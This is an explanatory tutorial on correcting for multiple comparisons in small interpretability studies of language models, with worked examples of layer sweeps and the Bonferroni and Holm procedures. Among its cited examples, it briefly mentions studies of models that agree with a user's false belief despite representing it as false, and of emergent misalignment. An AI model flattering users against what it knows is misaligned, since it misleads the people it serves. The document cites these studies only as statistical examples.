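# Correcting for multiple comparisons in small studies of model internals

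## Why testing many layers produces chance findings

Running many statistical tests at once raises the risk of false alarms, which is known as the multiple comparisons problem. Each test has a small chance of showing an effect where there is none, so a researcher who runs hundreds of tests will almost certainly find some false effects. The problem appears wherever tests are easy to run, as in genetics and brain imaging, and statisticians have worked on corrections for it since at least the 1950s. It also affects mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes as the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, turning what a network has learned into algorithms a person can follow. A single model has dozens of layers and thousands of smaller parts, one script can test them all, and the datasets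 are often tiny.

### The parts of a model and the two usual tests

Most of these studies concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes that list through a series of layers that each revise it. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) call the numbers at one layer and one token position an *activation*. The activations at one position, from the first layer to the last, form the *residual stream*. Each layer adds to the stream without erasing what is already there, so the activations at neighbouring layers have much in common.

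Each layer contains several attention heads, units that fetch information from other positions in the text. Mistral-7B, the open model that Robbani (2026) examined in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. Heads and neurons are parts of the architecture, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that *ReSAE* (2026) describes as splitting activations into sparse combinations of directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, of which only a few are active for any one token. Layers, heads, neurons and features are all *locations* in a model, and a *sweep* means running the same test at every location of one kind.

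Much of this research uses two tests. One is the *probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property off the activations at one location, such as whether a sentence is true or a film review is favourable. Researchers must score a probe on examples it was not trained on. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), each probe had 8,192 input numbers and only 100 examples, and a probe with so many more inputs than examples fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. Sawant and Krejčí point out that even when a probe is scored properly, it can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

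*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, and substitutes it for the matching activation while the model runs on a second prompt. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the first prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the second is "The Colosseum is in". If the patched model answers Paris where it would have answered Rome, the activation at that layer and position was enough to produce the first answer in the second context. A single patch is weak evidence, and in practice researchers repeat the experiment across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

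### One layer, one test

Suppose a researcher tests whether layer 16 of a 32-layer model represents truth by using a probe to classify 50 statements, 25 true and 25 false, that were not in the probe's training data. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no effect at the location tested. Here it means that layer 16 contains no information the probe can use, so each of the probe's 50 answers has a 50% chance of being correct.

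The probe gets 33 of the 50 statements right. Fifty coin tosses give 33 or more heads with probability 0.016. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although people often read it that way. To decide when to believe such a result, the researcher sets a *significance level* in advance, by custom 0.05, and counts a result as significant if its p-value is no higher. Here that takes at least 32 right answers (p = 0.032), since 31 give p = 0.059.

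The rule can produce two kinds of error. If layer 16 contains no relevant information and the probe gets 32 right by luck, the researcher reports a *false positive*. If the layer does contain relevant information but the probe gets only 30 right on these statements, the result is a *false negative*. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. With 50 statements, the test has a power of about 62% if the probe's true accuracy is 65%, and about 34% if it is 60%. In the second case, the researcher would miss the effect about two times in three.

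The significance level caps the risk of a false positive at 5%. In the coin-toss example the risk is 3.2%, because the number of right answers must be a whole number and no cutoff gives exactly 5%. The calculations below use 5%.

### From one layer to thirty-two

Now let the researcher run the test at every layer, and suppose that no layer holds anything. Each test has a probability of 0.95 of staying quiet. If the tests are independent, the probability that all m of them stay quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times, and the chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

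$$1-(1-0.05)^m$$

A sweep of m locations produces 0.05 × m false positives on average, because each location contributes an average of 0.05.

| Locations in the sweep | Chance of at least one false positive, if independent | Expected number of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 5% | 0.05 |
| 12 layers | 46% | 0.6 |
| 32 layers | 81% | 1.6 |
| 1,024 heads | over 99.9% | 51 |

A researcher who tests 32 layers of a model that doesn't represent the property being tested therefore has about an 80% chance of getting at least one false positive. Such a result rarely looks like chance, because a finding at any depth is easy to explain afterward. The researcher can say that an early layer reads the property from the words, or that a late layer is preparing an answer.

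The 81% figure depends on the layers being independent, and they are not. *ReSAE* makes this point about the residual stream, where each layer receives what earlier layers wrote. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) makes a similar point about heads, which share their inputs with the other heads in the same layer. A sweep also usually uses the same prompts at every location, so an oddity in the prompts can affect the results at many locations.

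Dependence between layers can change the chance of at least one false positive without changing the expected number. If all 32 layers were exact copies of one another, the 32 tests would amount to one. There would be a 5% chance that all were significant and a 95% chance that none were, so the chance of at least one false positive would fall from 81% to 5%. The expected number would still be 5% of 32, or 1.6. With eight independent groups of four identical layers, the chance of at least one false positive would be 34%, and the expected number would again be 1.6. Expected numbers add up whether or not the tests are related, so the figure of 51 heads holds however much the heads overlap.

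Dependence between layers makes false positives cluster, with long gaps between the clusters. Four adjacent significant layers in a sweep may therefore all result from the same chance fluctuation, even though they seem to confirm one another.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

The best-known demonstration comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it which emotion the people were feeling. They published the results as a poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, and later as a journal article of the same title. Functional MRI divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the standard analysis tests each voxel for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. The salmon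 scan covered 8,064 voxels, and 16 were significant at the 0.001 level after clusters of fewer than three voxels were discarded. Several formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

At a significance level of 0.001, about eight of 8,064 voxels should pass the test by chance. The salmon scan produced twice that many, in clumps. The clumping probably arose because the researchers had smoothed the images, as is usual, which spread each voxel's noise over its neighbours and made the tests dependent. The analysis also didn't account for noise that persists from one moment to the next, which can make p-values too small. Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests with two methods, one that limits the chance of any false positive and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. No voxel remained significant with either method, even when they relaxed the limit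 to 25%.

Bennett and colleagues were mocking the failure to correct for multiple comparisons. In their journal article, they counted 260 relevant studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage*, 67 of which reported no correction. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 reported none. Many researchers relied instead on a strict-looking significance level, such as 0.001, together with a minimum cluster size. A fixed level doesn't adjust for the number of tests. At 0.001, testing 1,024 independent heads still carries a 64% chance of at least one false positive, and testing the 130,000 voxels of a typical scan would produce about 130 false positives.

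*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a transformer language model that Google released in 2018. The experimenters set its weights at random, so it had the architecture of the real model but none of the training. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. At each layer they took the principal components of these averages, which are the directions along which the sentences differ most, and correlated every component with the sentiment label. They plotted the results in a grid with one cell for each layer and component, and coloured the cells whose p-value fell below 0.05, deliberately applying no correction. Some cells were coloured even though the network had learned nothing about sentiment.

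The correlations behind those cells can be very weak. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough for significance, yet it accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in the labels. If the components had no relation to sentiment, one cell in twenty would still reach significance by chance. The paper calls this the easy case and predicts that the coloured cells will probably not survive Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg, the two most familiar corrections. The comparison with the dead salmon is inexact, because the salmon takes in nothing from a photograph, while a random network still passes along some information about the words it receives, and a probe can detect it. Comparing the results with those from randomized networks helps with this problem, but correcting for multiple comparisons does not.

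### What counts as a small study

Sample sizes in this field depend heavily on what you count. A single prompt can contain hundreds of tokens, each with an activation at every layer, and a researcher can have the model answer the same prompt a hundred times, but hardly any of this adds independent evidence about how the model treats prompts in general. The relevant sample size is the number of independent repetitions of the *unit of replication*, which may be a prompt, a prompt pair, a model, or a training seed (one complete training run from its own random starting point).

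The two ways of counting can give very different sample sizes. Robbani patched activations between prompts that described different demographic groups. Each type of group had 240 items, made from 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions each, and Robbani used the 12 pairs as the sample for the main tests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts each distinct prompt, together with all its paraphrases and all the model's answers to it, as one unit. One central measurement has 75 of these units, and counting rows of data instead would have made the sample more than 100 times larger.

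Samples this small are common. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) includes probes on 77 distinct questions. It raises the concern that a weak probe might have needed more questions, and later extends the training set to 45,249. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) patches every candidate layer with the same 48 prompt pairs. Samples are even smaller when the unit is a seed, because each new seed may require a training run. *EVAF* (2026) has at most five seeds for any model and notes that having four limits its power. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) has three seeds and uses a two-sided sign test, which checks only whether the effect points the same way in every seed. The paper calculates that the p-value cannot fall below 0.25, so even perfect agreement among the seeds at a single location would not be significant by that test. A study is therefore small if it has a few dozen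 prompts, a dozen prompt pairs or a handful of seeds, even if those contain many thousands of tokens.

Small samples make chance findings larger, though they don't raise the false-positive rate of a valid test, which stays at 5% for 50 statements or 50,000. If a researcher uses 50 statements to probe 32 independent layers that contain no relevant information, the best layer will typically show an accuracy of 64%. With 1,000 statements, the best layer would show about 53%, which is too close to chance to look like a finding. Robbani measured the same effect on real activations. The study compares distances between the activations for 169 demographic groups, in six types, with distances between the groups' survey answers. Robbani shuffled the group labels, so that any match was due to chance, and recorded the best of the 1,024 heads each time. In the top 5% of shuffles, the best head's correlation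 was at least 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group, which would pass for a respectable finding in many fields.

Low power increases the share of significant results that are false. In a sweep of 32 layers where four carry the property, a test with 80% power finds 3.2 of them on average, and a test with 35% power finds 1.4. The other 28 layers contribute an average of 1.4 false positives in both cases, so about half of the significant layers in the weaker study are false positives. Low power also exaggerates the true findings. With 50 statements, a probe needs 64% accuracy to reach significance, so a layer with a true accuracy of 60% is significant only when chance raises its measured accuracy to at least 64%.

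## When several tests need a correction

Statisticians agree that testing 32 layers will usually produce at least one significant result even when no layer has a real effect, but they disagree about what a researcher should do about it. The debate developed in medicine, where it is still unresolved. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* (Wason, Stecher and Mander, 2014) reviewed 59 clinical trials with three or more groups of patients, published in four leading medical journals in 2012, and found that 49% had corrected for the number of comparisons.

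A *family* is the set of tests that one correction covers, and m is the number of tests in it. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in the family, which was 81% in the earlier sweep of 32 independent layers. The examples below use the Bonferroni correction because it multiplies every p-value by m, which makes the effect of the family's size easy to see.

### The case against correcting

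The best-known opponent of correction is Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, Rothman (1990) pointed out that the risk of rejecting a particular true null hypothesis is 5% whether the researcher examines one hypothesis or a billion. Testing layer 15 doesn't change the risk of a mistake at layer 14; it only adds another opportunity to make one.

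Rothman called correction an insurance policy against those mistakes, but it also causes researchers to miss more effects. He thought the protection wasn't worth this loss, for two reasons. First, routine correction rests on what he called the universal null hypothesis, the idea that chance is the first explanation to consider, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. Second, he thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong, because otherwise they would miss important findings. His first reason has some force for trained networks. Their activations are full of information about the text, so the hypothesis that no layer carries any information about the property being studied is often implausible before the study begins.

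Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objected that a correction makes the meaning of one result depend on unrelated tests. In his example, a patient's red-cell volume would count as abnormally low on its own, but as normal if the doctor had also ordered a platelet count. He also saw no principled limit on which tests to include in the correction. If the family includes every test in the paper, it could also include unpublished tests, tests in other papers on the same data, or every test the investigator has ever run. Routine correction would also reward researchers who split a study into papers with one p-value each.

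These complaints rest on a view about the purpose of a test. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed their theory of testing in the 1920s for repeated decisions. Perneger's example is a factory that checks a sample of light bulbs from each batch to decide whether to accept or reject the batch. A factory that took 20 samples from each batch and rejected the batch if any one looked bad would throw away too many good batches, so a correction makes sense there. Perneger denied that a scientist can use the same logic to work out what the data in one study show. He recommended that researchers describe which tests they ran and why, and leave the judgment to the reader.

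### What the defenders answer

Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replied to both. Perneger had claimed that a significant result after a Bonferroni correction shows only that the groups differ somewhere, not where. Frane answered that this is true of a single overall test but not of Bonferroni. Citing the statisticians Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari, he noted that Bonferroni provides strong control, meaning that it limits the family-wise error rate whichever null hypotheses are true. A researcher can therefore name layer 14 specifically if its result is significant after the correction.

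Strong control holds whether no layer carries the property (the universal null hypothesis) or some layers do. Suppose 20 of 32 layers carry it. If the tests on the other 12 are independent and each uses an uncorrected 0.05 threshold, there is a 46% chance of at least one false positive. A false positive would make a map of where the model stores the property wrong at that layer.

The objection that corrections miss real effects applies to any strict standard, and a researcher could equally well use it to defend a significance level of 0.20 for a single test. Frane recommends a larger sample. Where that isn't possible, he would have researchers hold back their claims until a stronger study confirms them. He calls the choice of which tests belong in a family "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", much like the choice of a sample size or of the 0.05 significance level.

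The two camps disagree less about sweeps than their papers' titles suggest. Perneger accepted correction in a few situations, such as when the same test is repeated in many subsamples with no prior reason to expect a difference between them, or when researchers search for significant associations without fixing hypotheses in advance. He also mentioned a healthy person who has a battery of laboratory tests at a general check-up. An unguided layer sweep is much closer to that check-up than to a single blood test ordered because of a symptom. Even in these cases, he thought that simply describing the tests would be enough.

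Rothman's willingness to chase false leads is harder to dismiss. It is sensible when checking a lead takes little work and the researcher does it before publishing. Someone who can rerun the test at layer 14 on 50 new statements the same afternoon loses little by following a bad lead. The argument is much weaker when each new data point requires a training run, or when the abstract reports the lead as a finding.

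### Three kinds of claim about layers

Some statisticians take a middle position, in which the need for a correction depends on what the study claims. Bender and Lange (2001), in *Adjusting for multiple testing*, require a correction in confirmatory studies, which set out to prove a hypothesis fixed in advance, whenever several tests are used to reach one conclusion. They would leave exploratory results uncorrected, provided the researcher labels them as exploratory and someone confirms them in a new study. They argue that researchers often choose exploratory tests based on the data, so no correction can make the p-values trustworthy.

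*When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) surveys the dispute and proposes a way to resolve it. According to the paper, the psychologist Mark Rubin distinguishes claims by how many tests must succeed. Three claims about a 32-layer model illustrate this distinction.

The researcher will claim that some layer carries truth if any of the 32 tests is significant, which Rubin calls disjunction testing. If no layer carries truth, the chance of making this claim is the family-wise error rate, so the claim needs a correction.

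A researcher who will claim that "every layer carries truth" only if all 32 tests succeed does not need a correction, and Frane agrees. The claim is false if even one layer is empty. If only layer 3 is empty, the researcher makes the false claim only when layer 3 passes by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. If two layers are empty and their tests are independent, both must pass by chance, which happens at most 0.25% of the time. However, requiring every test to succeed lowers power. Even if every layer carries truth and each test has 98% power, 32 independent tests all succeed only about 52% of the time.

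One of Bender and Lange's examples seems to contradict this. They compare three new treatments with a standard one and hold that the conclusion "all three differ from the standard" requires control of the family-wise error rate. By the argument just given, that conclusion alone doesn't require it. A correction becomes necessary if the researcher would have announced whichever treatments passed, even if not all three did. This can easily happen in a layer study, where a researcher who hoped all 32 layers would pass finds that 28 do and reports those instead.

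Whether the claim "Layer 14 carries truth" needs a correction depends on how the researcher chose the layer. If they chose it before seeing the results, there is one test and a 5% risk of a false positive. If they tested all 32 layers and reported the one with the lowest p-value, they would have made the same claim about any other layer that came out lowest, so the correction has to account for all 32 tests.

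| Claim | When the researcher makes it | Highest chance of a false claim without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Some layer carries truth | Any of the 32 tests succeeds | 81% |
| Every layer carries truth | All 32 tests succeed | 5% |
| Layer 14 does, chosen beforehand | The test at layer 14 succeeds | 5% |
| Layer 14 does, chosen for its p-value | Any of the 32 tests succeeds | 81% |

The 81% figure assumes that the layers are independent. Miguel García-Pérez (2023) would allow correction only for a joint null hypothesis, such as "no layer carries truth", and only when no single test of that hypothesis exists. Such a test often exists for layers. A researcher can average each prompt's patching effect over all 32 layers and test the average once, which gives one p-value but does not show which layers produce the effect.

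### Correcting for selection

Rubin would not correct what he calls individual testing, where each result bears only on its own null hypothesis. This leaves a loophole, because a researcher can describe any sweep that way. For example, they can treat a sweep of 32 layers as 32 separate questions and then write a paper about layer 14.

Hoffmann and colleagues make this charge with an example from drug testing. A company tests three doses of a drug, and only dose 3 gives a significant result. The company argues that it asked three questions and reached a separate conclusion on each: do not market dose 1, do not market dose 2, market dose 3. Under Rubin's rule, it does not need to correct, because each test concerned a different dose. It can claim the same under Bender and Lange's rule, because it never combined the results into one conclusion. But if the drug does nothing, the company still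 had three chances to get a false positive and market that dose.

Their own rule is that researchers should correct if and only if they emphasise some results because the p-values are small. It rests on a short argument:

1. Running many tests misleads nobody by itself. A reader who sees all 32 p-values, with equal weight on each, can see that one or two fall below 0.05 and that chance would produce about as many.
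2. Selection does mislead. The smallest of 32 p-values will be small even if every layer is empty, so a reader who takes it for the result of a single test will overrate it.
3. Authors select through interpretation as well as through omission. A title, an abstract or a recommendation can single out one result even if a table lists them all.
4. A correction is therefore due when small p-values decide what the authors stress, and only then.

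The rule also determines which tests belong to the family. If a researcher ranks m tests by p-value and emphasizes the top few, all m belong to the family, including those that go unmentioned. A test is outside the family if the researcher would have treated it the same way whatever its result.

When it is unclear whether a correction is needed, Hoffmann and colleagues suggest checking whether the interpretation would still make sense after the most neutral report possible: "the unadjusted *p*-values of the performed tests were x, y, and z." The company could publish that sentence without a correction, but recommending dose 3 would require one, because the recommendation depends on treating one of the three *p*-values differently from the others.

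The rule's proponents acknowledge several weaknesses. Emphasis is a matter of degree, so two readers of the same paper may disagree about it. Unless researchers register their plan beforehand, the rule cannot stop them from persuading themselves that they had always meant to focus on layer 14. Authors could also evade the rule by splitting a study into several papers.

A more serious problem is that readers will pick out the smallest p-value even when authors present every result evenly. The next team looking for a layer to intervene on will choose the one with the lowest p-value. Hoffmann and colleagues answer that authors should print corrected p-values beside the raw ones and advise readers who select results to use the corrected values. That is good advice for a sweep, where the extra column is easy to add. It also brings their position closer to Frane's in practice, because a careful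 author would then compute the correction in nearly every case.

### Five situations in a layer study

A researcher who plots the results for all 32 layers, prints every p-value and draws attention to none doesn't need a correction. The researcher can conclude very little, however, because Hoffmann and colleagues count rejecting any single null hypothesis as drawing attention to it. Even the claim "Truth becomes readable at layer 9" needs a correction if layer 9 is simply the first layer with a p-value below 0.05. This resembles a clinical trial that checks its data repeatedly and stops at the first significant result, for which Hoffmann and colleagues require a correction.

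A researcher who draws a conclusion from the number of significant layers has to compare it with the number that chance would produce, allowing for false positives that cluster in neighbouring layers. In an example about vitamins and mortality, Hoffmann and colleagues consider "two out of seven vitamins are independent risk factors" neutral enough to go uncorrected. This seems too generous. If none of the seven mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 30% chance that at least one came out significant, and the paper would then report that "one out of seven" was a risk factor.

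The most common case is a paper that tests many layers and reports only the best one. If it tested 32 layers, all 32 belong to the family of tests. Leaving out the p-value doesn't remove the need for a correction, because Hoffmann and colleagues apply their rule to any quantity that authors emphasize for being extreme, including confidence intervals. A report that probe accuracy peaks in layer 14 therefore needs the same caution as a p-value.

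When a researcher chooses one layer in advance, for instance because an earlier study on other prompts pointed to it, there is only one test and nothing to correct. Planning alone does not remove the need for a correction. Several statistics textbooks teach that it does, but Frane finds no scientific basis for that advice. A researcher who names five layers in advance, and would claim success at any of them, has a family of five tests and a 23% chance of a false positive if the tests are independent and none of the layers has a real effect. The choice of layer also must not depend on the data being tested, so choosing layer 14 after even an informal look at the same 50 statements counts as a sweep.

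Negative controls are tests in which the researcher expects no effect, such as a probe trained on shuffled labels or run on an untrained network. Hoffmann and colleagues leave controls out of the family of tests being corrected because researchers report them whatever the result. Including them would also discourage researchers from adding controls, since each one would make the main finding harder to establish. But if a study has ten independent controls and all are clean, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant, and a researcher who drops that one without reporting it is selecting results by p-value. A non-significant control also doesn't prove that there is no effect, because with only 50 statements the test would usually miss a real but modest leak.

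Unreported attempts do the most damage because readers cannot see them. A researcher who studies one layer but tries four prompt wordings, three token positions and two measures of success has run 24 analyses. If the analyses were independent and the layer had no real effect, there would be a 71% chance that at least one reached significance. In practice they overlap, so the true chance is lower, but nobody can calculate it from a paper that describes only the combination that worked. Repeating all 24 analyses at each of 32 layers gives a family of 768 tests.

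Hoffmann and colleagues treat choosing among analyses like any other form of selection. The researcher can correct over all the analyses, report the alternatives next to the preferred one, or combine them into a single result. All three options require a record of what the researcher tried. Sometimes the analyses can't be counted accurately, because the researcher adjusted the prompt slightly after each look at the data and would have adjusted it differently if the results had been different. Frane warns that in such cases, correcting only for the tests actually run gives false security. Bender and Lange would treat p-values from such a search as descriptive, whether corrected or not, and wait for new data.

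### Where to draw the family

In most cases, the family of tests to correct for includes every test whose result could have taken the reported one's place in the abstract. Hoffmann and colleagues apply this rule to an animal experiment with two treatments, two outcomes, four time points, three doses and two groups of mice, which makes 96 comparisons. One treatment is only a control that everyone expects to work. A response to low doses but not high ones, or only in the sicker mice, would suggest a failed experiment and would never be the headline result. That leaves two outcomes at four time points, so the family has eight tests.

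In another of their examples, 120 cancer patients were measured for 23,081 molecular markers of one type and 825 of another. If the researchers plan to report both types regardless of the results, each type is its own family, and one of the 825 markers passes. If they plan to report only the type that looks stronger, all 23,906 markers form one family. By the same reasoning, a researcher who tests 32 layers and 1,024 heads has two families if the paper will cover both, and one family of 1,056 if it will cover only whichever gives the stronger result.

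Wason and colleagues report that some statisticians would correct when a clinical trial tests several doses of one drug, but not when it tests unrelated drugs that share a control group to save money. Corrections were also more common in confirmatory trials that compared doses (8 of 12) than in those that compared separate treatments (6 of 20). The layers of one model are more like doses than unrelated drugs, because a success at any layer would support the same conclusion, that the model represents the property.

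Interpretability papers from 2026 group tests into families in quite different ways. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) attached a correct or an incorrect one-word answer to each of 300 queries and compared the two versions at every layer of seven models. Each model's layers form one family, corrected with Benjamini-Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. One measure, the model's attention to the words that determine the right answer, differed between the two versions at 39 of 41 layers in the largest model and at 15 of 17 in the smallest. Correcting within each model suits the paper because its main claims are about what all six usable models have in common, and a single exception would refute such a claim.

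A second test in the same paper falls outside this family. Marín found the layer at which each model's preference for the correct word was weakest after an incorrect answer, and tested whether the preference there differed from an even split. The paper mentions no correction for choosing the most extreme layer. A correction would not change the conclusion here, because the largest p-value among the six models is below 10⁻¹³, and multiplying it by 25 layers still gives less than 2.5 × 10⁻¹². In a study with a few dozen queries and a modest effect, omitting the correction could determine whether the result counts as significant.

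In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Manay Pandey (2026) studied attention heads that seem to be active both when a model judges a false statement and when it agrees with a user's false belief. The main experiments disabled or patched these heads as a group, using three methods in six models, which gave 18 tests. Pandey applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to all 18, and 14 passed. The thousands of individual heads don't count as separate tests, because each test treats the chosen heads as one unit. The paper lists the four failures with a proposed explanation for each and says which experiments Pandey skipped and why, so a reader who prefers a different family of tests can see most of what it would have to include.

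*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) describes a correction for a family of comparisons between groups of prompts, such as reasoning problems and lists of animals. One figure caption refers to "mock data", so the paper is useful here only as an example of how researchers choose which tests to include in the family. Its abstract gives the peak value of one measure over all the layers of each model, and the models have 12, 22 and 28 layers. Each peak is selected from many layers, so the layers belong in the family too, but the stated correction does not mention them.

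Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, avoided multiple comparisons across layers in their main analysis by testing only the final layer, which they chose because they considered it closest to the generated text. They still tested whether relevant background text shifts a model's internal representation of truth more than random text does across 160 combinations of four models, eight datasets and five kinds of random text. The table for the direction of the shift marks uncorrected p-values below 0.05 with an asterisk, and an appendix gives the Bonferroni-corrected version.

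That table has 62 asterisks, and chance would produce about eight if the kind of text made no difference. The number of tests is therefore unlikely to explain the general finding that relevant text often has a larger effect. The results for single models are less certain. Qwen, one of the two smaller models, has four asterisks in 40 combinations, where chance would produce about two. Three of the four come from the same dataset, so they could reflect a real effect limited to that dataset or a single chance result that appears three times.

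The choice of family can change whether a result is significant, even with the same data. Suppose a probe at layer 14 classifies 35 of 50 new statements correctly, which has a p-value of 0.0033. The table applies the Bonferroni correction to that result.

| Family | Tests | Corrected p-value | Significant at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14 alone, chosen beforehand | 1 | 0.0033 | Yes |
| Layer 14 with five groups of prompts | 5 | 0.017 | Yes |
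| Twelve middle layers, chosen beforehand | 12 | 0.040 | Yes |
| Six models by three methods | 18 | 0.059 | No |
| All 32 layers | 32 | 0.11 | No |
| All 32 layers with four prompt wordings | 128 | 0.42 | No |

Each of these families could be the right one for some study. Suppose a researcher tests all 32 layers, finds the best result at layer 14, and then decides that only the twelve middle layers were ever of interest. The adjusted p-value would fall from 0.11 to 0.040. Readers of the finished paper could not detect the change, so researchers need to record the family before they know the p-values.

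## Controlling the chance of any false positive: Bonferroni, Holm and the maximum statistic

After deciding which tests belong to the family, a researcher can limit the family-wise error rate (FWER), the chance of at least one false positive among those tests. This is the strictest of the common guarantees. A procedure controls the FWER at 5% if this chance never exceeds 5%. In a study that tests 32 layers, one false positive counts as a failure just as much as ten do.

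The 5% is a share of all the studies a researcher might run, including those that find nothing. Hemerik (2026) gives the extreme case in *Multiple Testing*. If no layer has an effect, at most 5% of studies report a significant layer, but all of those studies are wrong.

### Weak and strong control

Weak control limits the FWER only when every null hypothesis is true, whereas strong control, as before, limits it whichever ones are true.

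The difference between weak and strong control matters whenever one layer has a real effect. Suppose a researcher tests the average patching effect over all 32 layers, then tests each layer at an uncorrected 0.05 only if the average is significant. When no layer has an effect, the average is significant at most 5% of the time, so this plan has weak control. Now suppose layer 20 has an effect large enough to make the average significant in nearly every study, and the other 31 layers have none. The researcher will nearly always test those 31 layers, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 80%. A claim about a particular layer therefore needs strong control.

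### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by m, which is the same as comparing the raw p-values with α/m, where α is the FWER the researcher will accept. For twelve layers and α = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.00417.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. For each of these, a valid p-value falls at or below α/m with probability at most α/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound or Boole's inequality. Therefore

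$$\text{FWER} = P(\text{some true null has } p \le \alpha/m) \;\le\; m_0 \times \frac{\alpha}{m} \;\le\; \alpha$$

The argument works for any m₀, so the control is strong. It also doesn't assume that the tests are independent. If two layers tend to produce false positives together, the sum counts those occasions twice, so the true FWER is lower than the sum. Many descriptions get this wrong. *Multiple comparison correction methods for whole-body magnetic resonance imaging*, for example, lists independence among Bonferroni's assumptions but also states that the thresholds stay valid without it. The mistake may come from the formula 1 − (1 − 0.05)^m for uncorrected tests, which does require independence.

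For twelve layers with no real effect, the true FWER under Bonferroni is 4.9% if the layers are independent and 0.4% if they are exact copies. It can reach the full 5% only if no two layers ever produce a false positive in the same study.

The proof requires each p-value to be valid at the corrected cutoff. An approximate test on a few dozen prompts can have close to the right error rate at a cutoff of 0.05 but a very inaccurate one at 0.004, because the approximation is usually worst for extreme results.

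Researchers often report each location's *adjusted p-value*, which is the smallest α at which the procedure would call that location significant. For Bonferroni, this is the p-value multiplied by the number of tests, capped at 1. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) adjusts the cutoff instead. It compares probe results across models and relations, and allows a 1% chance of any false positive over 120 tests, so each test needs a p-value of at most 0.01/120, or about 0.00008.

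Bonferroni also works for confidence intervals. If a researcher computes a 99.58% interval at each of twelve layers, all twelve intervals will simultaneously contain their true values at least 95% of the time. With roughly normal estimates, these intervals are about 46% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. Hemerik points out that most other corrections have no equally simple version for intervals. This is a good reason to use Bonferroni when the size of an effect matters more than whether it exists.

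### Holm's procedure

The statistician Sture Holm published an improvement in 1979 that makes no additional assumptions. It has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger than that, stop and declare nothing significant.
3. Otherwise, declare that location significant and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after it with α/(m − 2), and so on.
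4. Stop at the first p-value above its cutoff. That location and all those after it are not significant, even if a later p-value would meet its own cutoff.

The table applies both corrections to twelve invented p-values, one for each layer of a small model, sorted by p-value rather than by layer depth. Seven are below 0.05 before correction.

| Rank | p-value | Holm's cutoff | Bonferroni-adjusted | Holm-adjusted | Significant after correction |
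|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.05/12 = 0.00417 | 0.0096 | 0.0096 | Both |
| 2 | 0.0043 | 0.05/11 = 0.00455 | 0.0516 | 0.0473 | Holm only |
| 3 | 0.0049 | 0.05/10 = 0.00500 | 0.0588 | 0.0490 | Holm only |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.05/9 = 0.00556 | 0.108 | 0.081 | Neither |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05/8 = 0.00625 | 0.192 | 0.128 | Neither |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.05/7 = 0.00714 | 0.288 | 0.168 | Neither |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.05/6 = 0.00833 | 0.492 | 0.246 | Neither |
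| 8 | 0.11 | 0.05/5 = 0.01 | 1 | 0.55 | Neither |
| 9 | 0.24 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 1 | 0.96 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 11 | 0.61 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 12 | 0.85 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | 1 | 1 | Neither |

Bonferroni compares all twelve p-values with 0.00417 and finds one significant layer. Holm finds three and stops at the fourth, where the p-value of 0.009 is above the threshold of 0.00556. Benjamini-Hochberg would find six, but it limits the expected share of false positives among the findings rather than the chance of any false positive.

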